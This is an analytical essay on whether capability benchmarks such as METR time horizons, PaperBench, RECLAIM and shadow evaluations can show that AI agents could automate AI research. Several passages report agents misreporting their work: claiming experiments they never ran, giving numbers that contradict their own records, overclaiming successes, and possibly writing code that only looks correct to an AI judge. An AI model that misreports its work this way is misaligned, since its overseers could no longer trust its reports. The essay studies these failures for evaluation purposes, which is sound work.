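How long a low score remains valid depends heavily on the starting horizon, as METR's figures show. A horizon that doubles every four months takes almost a year to grow from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours, but only about seven months from 5 hours 50 minutes. Subtracting METR's 60-day allowance for internal models leaves about five months. On these pessimistic assumptions, OpenAI would have passed 20 hours in late April 2026, about a month before the six months were over. METR regarded 20 hours as still safe, so this doesn't refute its conclusion. But METR named no horizon at which the danger would begin, so outsiders can't work out when that conclusion would have failed.

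A developer has to retest well before its margin runs out. Suppose it has a fourfold margin and a doubling time of four months, so the margin lasts eight months. Its internal models are two months ahead of its public one, testing takes two weeks, and putting stronger safeguards in place takes two months. It should start the next test after about three and a half months. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 104 days apart, which is close to this interval.

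METR can't always keep up with new models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and in early September 2026 its tracker still listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published time horizon. A developer should also retest, even if the last test was recent, whenever it finds a much better scaffold, finishes an unusually large training run or gives its staff a stronger model.

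### When the trend breaks

All of these calculations assume that the growth rate holds. METR said it could not rule out that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute would break the trend, and that it had been making forecasts of this kind for only about eight months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative".

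A margin runs out sooner if the horizon jumps suddenly or starts growing faster. If the horizon doubles every four months, a fourfold margin lasts eight months. A new training method that suddenly doubles the horizon would cut that to four months, and one that quadruples it would leave no margin. If the pace of growth doubles instead, the margin also lasts only four months, and a developer that retests every six months will retest too late.

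The pace of progress at Anthropic may already have roughly doubled, since METR estimates that the company's scores on Epoch's index have accelerated 1.9-fold. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At Anthropic's earlier rate of about 16 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.75 months, and at 1.9 times that rate it would double about every two months. The conversion is rough, and the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest update shows no such acceleration across the industry.

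The acceleration began in October 2025, about a month before METR published its forecast for OpenAI, but METR could establish this only a year later, using Anthropic's internal data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so an evaluator who watched only for unusually large training runs would have missed it.

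Time horizons are too imprecise to reveal a break in the trend quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. By the time results from later models show whether such an acceleration was real, a fourfold margin may have shrunk to twofold.

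A low score can still support the claim that an older or much weaker model can't dangerously automate AI research, provided that the margin below the cut-off is many times larger than the likely growth in the horizon and the claim has an end date. For a developer's best models, someone with access to internal results must also be able to withdraw the claim as soon as progress speeds up. If the horizon could grow past the cut-off before that person would notice, the low score no longer supports the claim.

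## What a high score on paper replication shows

Replication benchmarks look like good candidates for ruling in automated research, because an agent has to rebuild published experiments from a written description and get the same results. The best known is PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025), which OpenAI researchers released in April 2025. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 lists it among its tests of AI self-improvement. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues suggest that a model with a high score on PaperBench would have "a non-trivial capacity to tackle real-world ...".

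### How PaperBench works

Starace and colleagues began with papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had chosen for special presentation in 2024. They removed papers that lacked substantial experiments or enough detail to reproduce, and papers that needed several machines, new data from human participants or closed models such as GPT-4. They contacted 42 authors of suitable papers and used the papers of the 20 who agreed to help write the grading criteria.

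The agent receives the paper, clarifications from its authors, and a computer with one graphics processor (GPU) and internet access. It has to write all the code itself, without seeing the authors' code or the grading criteria, and submit a script that regenerates the paper's results. The evaluators run this script on a fresh machine, which helps them tell real results from numbers the agent copied from the paper.

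A rubric divides each paper into small requirements, 8,316 in all. Each requirement concerns one of three things:

- **Code development:** whether the code appears to implement part of the method correctly.
- **Execution:** whether a particular experiment ran.
- **Result match:** whether the outcome agrees with the paper's.

Grading one attempt by hand takes tens of hours, so a language model marks each requirement as a pass or a fail.

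In the main test in 2025, agents had up to 12 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Most of the models often stopped early, claiming they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. With a scaffold that kept it from stopping early, o1 reached 24.4%. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. At first o1 was ahead because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it barely improved after the first hour.

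### How partial credit becomes a percentage

One of the 20 papers introduces functional reward encodings (FRE), a way of training an agent on data without a set goal so that it can later pursue a new goal after seeing a few examples of what earns a reward. The rubric for this paper has a single requirement at the top, to reproduce the paper. Below it are broad requirements, such as setting up the datasets and implementing the methods, which divide further until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. One of the smallest requires the code to sort rewards into 32 bins by rescaling them to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. The judge scores each of the smallest requirements 1 or 0. Each higher requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top, as a percentage, is the paper's score.

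Suppose the FRE rubric had only three main branches: set-up (weight 1), methods (weight 3), and experiments (weight 4). Only the methods weight comes from the real rubric. One agent completes the set-up and writes all the methods correctly, but never gets an experiment to run. It scores (1 + 3 + 0)/8, or 50%. Another completes the set-up and two-thirds of the methods, then runs a quarter of the experiments and matches their results. It also scores 50%, from (1 + 2 + 1)/8. The first agent has shown only that its code looks right to a judge, while the second has shown that it can take an experiment from description to result.

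The 2025 results had this problem too:

| | Code development | Execution | Result match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, not allowed to stop early | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

o1 earned almost a quarter of the total credit without any measurable success at matching results. Even the best human attempts earned less than a tenth of the credit for results, so 48 hours may be too short for anyone to finish. An overall score therefore says little about replication unless evaluators also publish the score for each type of requirement. *PRBench* (2026), a replication benchmark in physics, offers another remedy. Alongside the average, it reports how often an agent scores above 0.9 on every part of a task.

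### The best scores so far

The highest published score on the full benchmark appears to be 33.7%, reported in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026). The system used GLM-5 in a scaffold where several specialised agents keep their plans, logs and diagnoses in shared files. Its scores on individual papers ranged from 8% to 61%. In November, *CLEAR* (Liu, Song et al., 2026) reported 29.9% for a cheaper system and still used 33.7% as its point of comparison.

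The rise since 2025 is hard to measure, because Chen and colleagues used a newer model as the judge and gave agents 24 hours. Their results again show that elicitation affects scores. GLM-5 scored only 22.6% with a basic scaffold, but with the better one it beat the 29.5% that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored in the Codex scaffold. A stronger model in a scaffold built for this kind of work might score much higher, but no such result appears to be public for the leading models of late 2026.

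Nobody has yet published a high score on the full PaperBench test. Some published scores look far better, but they come from PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version in which nobody runs the code and the judge grades only code development. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.7% on it, just ahead of a rival system's 73.5%. Starace and colleagues found that o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48, where 1 is perfect). Hu and colleagues warn that code can run, and even produce plausible results, while leaving out what matters in the paper, for example by replacing the paper's algorithm with a generic training loop.

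### Newer replication tests

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, avoid much of the difficulty with partial credit by choosing one result per paper in advance. For a paper about adapting image models, for instance, the agent has to reach an accuracy of 79.42% on a particular dataset, within a stated tolerance, in an experiment that it ran itself. The benchmark has 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. Agents may use whatever the authors released, which determines how much they have to rebuild:

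| What the authors released | What the agent must do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model first | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

Salunkhe and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, and ran each agent once per paper in a simple scaffold. These rates are therefore poor evidence of what the best models can do.

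The failures are more informative. In the middle group, where agents had to train the model first, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result on 22 of 33 papers but fully reproduced only 9. Across all groups, the most common mistake was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, which happened in 63 of 400 runs. Agents that rebuilt a method successfully usually checked it this way before using compute on it. Failed runs used only 29% of their compute budget on average, so most agents gave up, or thought they had finished, with plenty left. In another 76 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully and still missed the target. No people attempted the same papers under the same conditions, so it is unclear how many of these misses were the agent's fault.

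Despite its name, *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) had six automated research systems write new manuscripts from summaries of eight prize-winning ICML 2025 papers, rather than replicate those papers. Two of the eight were position papers, which argue for a view. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, and automated reviewers accepted 10. Human reviewers then assessed those 10 and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. CycleResearcher, a system that doesn't run experiments, had the lowest rate, at 33%.

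The systems used older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the 59% is probably out of date. The weakness in the grading still applies. Reviewers who see only a manuscript judge whether the research sounds right, so a system can do well without reproducing anything.

CORE-Bench is easier than PaperBench or RECLAIM because agents start with the authors' code, and because its creators excluded papers whose results they couldn't reproduce. RExBench instead tests whether agents can implement an extension to a paper, given the paper, its code and an expert's description of the extension.

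### What could make a score too high

A model may have seen the answers in its training data, which is called contamination. The original code for almost all of the PaperBench papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought that the models of early 2025 were probably too old to have learned from it, but expected that this could change. Developers have since had two more years to collect the code, along with later work that builds on it. PaperBench forbids agents to visit the original code, and 10 of the 646 original runs scored zero for using forbidden sources, but this rule can't stop a model from remembering code it saw in training.

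A model that had memorized the authors' code still wouldn't earn full marks, because that code often covers only part of the paper. There is also little sign that memorization has made the benchmark easy. GPT-5.5 scored 14% on the FRE paper in 2026, compared with an average of 31% for o1 a year earlier, though the judges and scaffolds were different. If a future model suddenly scored 90%, evaluators would still need to repeat the test on papers it can't have seen.

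Some newer benchmarks are designed to reduce contamination. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) describes a test set containing only papers released after 2025. *NERFIFY* (2026), which covers 3D scene reconstruction, includes ten papers with no public code, which experts implemented themselves. Salunkhe and colleagues can rebuild RECLAIM from each year's conferences, but all four models they tested came out after the papers. Agents did worst on the papers without released code, where memorised code is least likely to help. That fits with contamination, but the simpler explanation is that the other papers came with code the agents could run.

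The judge can also be wrong. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with human graders, PaperBench's original judge scored 0.94 for matching results but only 0.72 for code development, where agents earned most of their points. Hu and colleagues cite research by Baumgärtner and Gurevych in which even strong language models found only 46.7% of the real discrepancies between papers and their code.

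Random errors by the judge don't necessarily favour strong agents. If the judge is right 85% of the time, whether or not the agent has met a requirement, an agent that meets 20% of the requirements would score 29%, and one that meets 90% would score 78%. A more serious problem in interpreting a high score is that agents may learn to write code that looks correct to a language model. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out such loopholes. *SA-Bench* (2026) adds that existing benchmarks don't classify the ways an agent's code departs from the paper, so the score doesn't distinguish a harmless substitution from one that undermines the result.

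RECLAIM protects against this better, because its judge traces each reported number to the experiment that produced it and gives zero for a number copied from the paper. The judge's agreement with human graders was 0.82 on the same scale. A high success rate on RECLAIM would therefore be more convincing than the same percentage on PaperBench.

### What replication supplies

A score that survived these checks would show that the agent could read a technical description and fill in the gaps, write a large body of code, run experiments, work out why they failed and keep going until it reached a specified result. It would show this only for fairly small experiments. In 2025, the scripts that PaperBench agents submitted ran for an average of five and a half minutes. The most compute-intensive RECLAIM papers had a budget of 96 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and only one of 48 attempts at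 them succeeded.

Replication also leaves out much of what a researcher has to do, because the benchmark's creators and the original authors have already done it:

- **A worthwhile question.** Conference reviewers had accepted every paper in PaperBench and RECLAIM, and had marked out the PaperBench papers as especially good. A researcher has to find a question that deserves months of work before anyone has reviewed the answer.
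- **A method known to work.** When a replication fails, the agent can usually assume that its own code is at fault. When a new idea fails, the researcher has to decide whether to fix the code or abandon the idea.
- **A target result.** The agent can compare its numbers with the paper's and notice a mistake. A researcher who gets an unexpected number has no published answer to check it against.
- **A stopping point.** A replication is finished when the results match. In original research, someone has to judge when the evidence is good enough, or when more work is no longer worth the cost.
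- **An affordable experiment.** Starace and colleagues removed papers that needed several machines. Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest experiment that would still support each paper's main claim, and set a compute budget for it. A researcher has to find that cheap experiment and argue for its share of the company's chips.

An agent could therefore score 100% on either benchmark without making these decisions, so even a perfect score can't rule in full automation. The missing decisions are also hard to add to a replication test, because grading requires having the paper's question and result in advance.

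### Why a high score would still matter

The best argument for taking a high score seriously is that execution is a large share of research work. Salunkhe and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly let agents run experiments while they themselves judge which results to trust. Suppose that writing code, running experiments and fixing them takes 70% of a team's time, and that agents do all of it ten times faster. By the formula given earlier, the team would work 1/(0.30 + 0.07), or about 2.7, times as fast, even if the agents contributed no ideas. If checking the agents' work took another 20% of the team's original time, the speed-up would fall to about 1.8.

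Replication is itself useful to an AI company. Other groups publish thousands of papers a year, and most companies can try only a few of the ideas. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need at least several days to replicate one of the papers in their benchmark. The RECLAIM runs cost about $12 each in computing, or $66 per success. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because RECLAIM requires only one result per paper. But at anything near that price, a company could test every promising new method.

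The replications would still have to be checked to find out which had worked. Agents claimed success in 128 of the RECLAIM runs, but the judge confirmed only 73 successes. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27. As long as agents are this bad at judging their own work, people or a separate checking system will have to do it.

A high score would also remove a reason to think that models are far from automating research. In 2025, Starace and colleagues saw agents write sensible plans and then fail to carry them out. This inability to sustain a long project was good evidence that the agents couldn't do a researcher's job. An agent that reliably reproduced new papers from scratch would not have that weakness, so evaluators who wanted to rule out automated research would have to show that it lacked some other essential skill.

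## Why replicating papers does not show an ability to choose research questions

Choosing what to research, often called ideation, takes three abilities: generating ideas, predicting which will work, and abandoning those that fail. The third can be as hard as the others because, when a small trial shows no gain, a team has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the trial was too small.

Replicating a paper requires only small research choices. An agent may have to guess a setting that the paper omits, or reject one reading of a vague sentence because it gives the wrong numbers. But the paper supplies the main idea, so an agent with a high replication score may be good or bad at choosing research questions. To find out which, researchers have begun to give agents problems with no published answer, or with the answer removed.

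### The shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference but not yet public, so the agents couldn't have learned the findings in training or looked them up. The papers' authors worded the questions without hinting at a promising approach, and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The graders had spent months on the same questions, whereas ordinary reviewers know much less about a paper's subject and disagree a lot. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

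One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm to warn users when a certain kind of model for tabular data was becoming less accurate on new data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for GPUs and full access to the web.

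The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened to work around a bug in the scaffold, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. The agents' engineering surprised the collaborators who had made predictions beforehand, because nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

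The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on tabular data 1 out of 6. Both graders thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ones, so generating ideas was not the main problem.

The agents judged those hypotheses badly. Each agent started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and dropped it after a weak result, so it ended up with its least interesting idea. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tabular agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no alarm of the required kind was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

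The agents abandoned good ideas too early and then held on to bad papers too long. Their automated reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. More patience would have fixed only the early abandonment of good ideas, and the agents largely ignored an instruction to spend longer exploring.

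Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex scaffold. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data, but its experiments were also too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't just report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. No other human team attempted the same questions in six days, so it is unclear how well a good researcher would have done. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The papers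 were clearly rejected, but the co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or became fixated on their first approach.

### Withholding the method

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) avoids subjective grading. It takes five papers that leading conferences highlighted in 2025 and keeps the data, the scoring code and the older methods used as baselines, but removes each paper's new method. An agent has to devise its own method and beat the baselines.

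An agent using GPT-5 beat the best baseline in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run was on a task about explaining predictions from time series. The agent scored 0.589 on one measure, above the published method's 0.463, although its best score on a second measure was below the baseline. An agent can therefore occasionally outdo a good human idea, but not reliably.

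The agents' ideas were also much less varied than they looked. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, more than 20 runs produced the same basic approach under different names. Agents tended to settle on one idea early, often influenced by the baseline code, and make small changes to it.

But poor ideas don't fully explain the low scores. Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave the agent a short description of the withheld method, and it still fell short of the baselines. In one case its plan described the method correctly, but the component that was supposed to generate training data never produced any. They conclude that execution limited the agent more than ideation did. An agent that can't carry out a proven idea will score badly however good its judgement is, so ResearchGym is weaker evidence about judgement than the 1-in-15 figure suggests. The shadow evaluations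 separate execution from judgement better, because with a newer model and 300 times the initial model budget, the engineering mostly worked but the research still failed.

### Letting agents choose the question

Both of these tests give the agent a problem to solve. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a broad topic, such as computer vision or operating system design, and let them find a question, run experiments and write a paper. Three agents each attempted all 13 topics three times, producing 117 papers.

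| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an AI reviewer that saw only the paper (out of 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Fall in score when AI reviewers also saw the code and logs | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Papers that didn't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

On the first row, Claude Code slightly outscored the average human submission to ICLR, another leading conference, at 5.42. This is weak evidence of the papers' quality, because the same reviewer would have accepted 52% of the human papers that ICLR rejected. After inspecting the code and results, Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top venue. Codex's average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when some of the topics were rerun on more powerful chips.

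This is good evidence that the agents ran weak experiments and sometimes misreported them, but weaker evidence that they chose poor questions, because the human inspection deliberately covered integrity and left novelty to the AI reviewers. The choice of question can still affect integrity, since an agent can avoid most false claims by attempting very little. Codex was the most honest of the three, but 87% of its papers were empirical studies, many of them presented as small pilots.

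Two papers from October 2026 suggest the same conclusion. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and completed five papers. AI reviewers rated them borderline or better for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions. The kind of research the agent did also depended on the one or two sentences that set the area, so whoever wrote those sentences helped choose the questions.

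*Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on unpublished follow-up directions from scientists at US national laboratories, in fields ranging from plasma physics to scientific machine learning. Each agent wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Meeting every condition is a demanding standard, but the integrity failures don't depend on it. Because the scientists supplied the directions, these failures again mostly concern work done after someone has chosen the question.

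### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

Asking experts to rate proposals would be a much cheaper way to test ideation. Language models looked very good in an early study of this kind, in which reviewers gave AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and human ideas 4.84, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the advantage remained when people carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 experienced researchers an idea from either a human expert or an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and could change experimental details but not the central method. Reviewers then graded the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

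| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost almost two points overall, compared with 0.63 for the human ones. When each idea counts once, the difference after execution isn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better in the end. It does show that the AI ideas' original lead was illusory and that a proposal's score before execution is a poor guide to its value. The model is long out of date, so the size of the drop may be quite different now.

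In most cases, the reviewers' scores before execution were only weakly correlated with their scores afterwards. If experts can't predict very well which ideas will work, an AI system wouldn't need to predict very well to match them. Researchers may do better with ideas in their own specialism, where they can draw on years of failed experiments, but the study didn't test that.

### Requests from real projects

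The most recent evidence concerns smaller decisions. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 75 requests that researchers made to such agents during real projects. Each agent starts with the project as it stood when the request was made, including outdated files and failed attempts, and must respect earlier decisions that still apply. An agent passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist.

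GPT-6.1-Sol passed 66.2% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9%. The other five models each passed less than 40%. Across all seven, the average pass rate was 86% on the parts of tasks about data and software set-up and 71% on code, but only 59% on experimental design and 57% on execution. In one failure, a model planned a comparison between methods and recorded their costs, but did not specify how to give each the same computing budget, so any difference in the results could have come from unequal budgets.

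This supports a distinction between writing code and deciding what the code should test, though the distinction is less clear for the best models. Opus 5.5 had pass rates of 76% on design and 77% on code. GPT-6.1-Sol had a wider gap, with 73% on design and 85% on code.

ARE-bench also allows a rough comparison with replication. Lin and colleagues cite a developer-reported score of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max on PaperBench Code-Dev, the code-only version, well above the scores given earlier. The same model passed only 37.8% of ARE-bench tasks. Much of the difference comes from the scoring, because PaperBench gives partial credit and the model satisfied 85% of individual checklist items on ARE-bench. Comparing 93% with 38% therefore exaggerates how much harder the ARE-bench tasks are.

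In every ARE-bench task, a researcher had already chosen the question. The benchmark shows that recent models can make many of the decisions within a project, but it doesn't show whether they could have decided to start it.

### Whether search can replace taste

Perhaps an AI system doesn't need to be good at choosing research questions. Human researchers need to choose well because experiments are expensive and their time is limited. A system that can test thousands of mostly mediocre ideas might find a good one without being able to recognise it in advance.

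If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the earlier calculation for repeated attempts applies. A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten, and who tests ten, has a 65% chance of at least one success. A system whose ideas work one time in a hundred needs about 100 tests to match that, and with 1,000 tests it almost always gets at least one success. If a fraction *p* of ideas work and each test takes an amount *c* of resources, each success takes *c*/*p* on average. A system with a tenth of the researcher's success rate is therefore just as efficient if each of its tests takes a tenth of the resources.

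Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human results at training a small language model faster and at using weak models to train stronger ones. In each case a program could score the attempts. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a system that searches this way. It groups its ideas into broad directions, ranks them, sends the most promising to parallel agents and uses the results to propose more. They argue that testing ideas takes most of the resources and proposing them takes few. They also show that, in theory, searching widely helps most when there are many plausible directions but few good ones, which is also when a researcher would most want good taste.

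On ten tasks with automatic scoring, AIM beat the strongest rival by 1.6 percentage points on one group of tasks and 4.9 on the other, and reached the rival's best score up to 3.1 times faster. AIM estimates which ideas are promising and checks whether each program implements the idea it is supposed to test. Some ability to choose between ideas therefore seems to save time even when tests require few resources.

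The calculation overestimates how well search would do if the ideas are alike. The 20 or more ResearchGym runs that used the same recipe were closer to one idea than to 20. But those agents made only about eight scored attempts per run, so their failure isn't a fair test of what thousands of attempts could do.

Noise is a bigger problem. Suppose an experiment detects 80% of good ideas but also passes 5% of bad ones. If a system tests 1,000 ideas and 1% are good, eight good ideas and about 50 bad ones pass, so only 14% of its apparent successes are real. If 10% are good, as with the better researcher, 64% are real. Poor taste therefore makes successes rarer and results harder to trust. If the experiment takes ten minutes, the system can repeat it on every idea that passed, which raises the 14% to about 72%, but this may be impractical if it takes a month.

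Cost matters in the same way. A thousand experiments at $10 each come to $10,000, which any AI company can afford. At $100,000 each, they come to $100 million. The largest training runs cost far more than $100,000 each, so nobody can try a thousand versions of them. Researchers can search on small models instead, but then they have to judge which results will carry over to large ones.

Some research also has no obvious score. A program can't easily check whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is correct or whether a new benchmark measures anything useful. People can make some of these problems searchable by devising a score, and an agent might learn to do the same, but choosing the score is then the hard part of the research.

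The argument therefore holds for fast experiments with reliable scores, such as making code run faster, but is much weaker for costly, noisy or large-scale ones. The danger depends on how much of AI progress comes from each kind. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving results on well-defined measures, an agent that chooses research questions poorly could still speed up AI development a great deal.

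### These failures are low scores too

Citing the failures above as proof that agents lack research judgement is a rule-out, and it has to meet the same conditions as any other. Sample size is the easiest condition to check. By the earlier calculation, an agent that fails both of two independent attempts could still have a success rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit falls to 18% after 15 failures, the number for each agent in *Into the Unknown*, and to about 7% after 39, the number for each agent in the auto-research study. These limits apply only to the scaffolds, budgets and kinds of question tested.

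Better elicitation might have raised the scores. In the shadow evaluations, the OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Earlier trials with the model's reasoning switched off produced much worse papers, so at least one setting made a large difference. But the run with 14 restarts failed in much the same way as the run with five, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw set-up after the trials, with little success.

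None of these checks involved training a model for research judgement. The automated reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the agents then failed to fix, which suggests that a developer could use such reviews as a training signal. This would work only if the reviewers can tell good research from bad. The shadow evaluations can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

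The evidence also comes from older models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the best available, ResearchGym's main results come from GPT-5, and the study of executed ideas used a model from 2024. The agents in the shadow evaluations showed poor judgement, and it is reasonable to expect the same of the leading models of late 2026. Evaluators could test this by repeating the shadow evaluations with more unpublished papers and each developer's own research tools.

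## Why task scores do not show compute allocation or sustained self-improvement

An AI system that chose good research questions would still have to decide how much computing power to give each one. AI companies have more promising experiments than chips to run them on. If twenty teams each ask for ten medium-sized experiments in a month, and the company can run only a hundred, someone has to refuse half the requests or shrink them all. A system could do every team's task perfectly and still divide the computing power badly.

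A lot of compute depends on allocation decisions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% went to experiments.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Benchmarks mostly avoid this decision by giving each agent a small, fixed compute budget. The agent has to use it sensibly, but doesn't have to compete with anyone else for chips.

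RE-Bench tests part of the skill of allocating compute, because its problems reward agents that use compute efficiently within a task. But it gives the agent the problem and the machines, so the agent doesn't have to compare its problem with others that need the same chips, or decide whether the problem is worth solving. The agent also doesn't have to risk an expensive training run on its result.

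That last decision is especially hard to score. Suppose that, in small trials, one idea cuts the cost of training by 20% and another cuts it by 5%. If the bigger saving has a one in ten chance of surviving at full scale and the smaller one has a nine in ten chance, the expected savings are 2% and 4.5%. The company should scale up the second idea, but a benchmark that scores the small trial would rank the first one higher. To find out which idea saves more at full scale, evaluators would have to pay for the large experiments.

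Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small-scale success that didn't carry over well. Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, but the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". The agents designed every experiment themselves, which is impressive research, but Anthropic still had to work out whether the method deserved a larger budget.

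Small trials can also make a good idea look poor. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that the algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. Some improvements therefore help mainly in large models. However, Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments and might find better ways to do so.

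Being able to extrapolate from small experiments greatly increases how much a company can learn from the same compute. With the compute for its largest training run, it could instead run 1,000 experiments if it can trust results at a thousandth of that size, but only ten if it needs a tenth of that size. A system that could identify which small results to trust could therefore get a hundred times as many useful experiments from the same chips.

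Anthropic has published one measure of a related skill, choosing the next step in a research session. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice was poor. In another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The comparison can track progress between models, but it covers a single decision within one session, whereas a company has to divide its chips among many projects.

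CSET lists compute allocation as one of a research scientist's tasks. At the start of 2026, it knew of no benchmarks for ideation or for "strategy and leadership", which includes setting directions and priorities. Researchers have since begun to test ideation, as the previous section described. A realistic test of strategy would need training code, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep these materials private, and a model may have seen any public ones in training.

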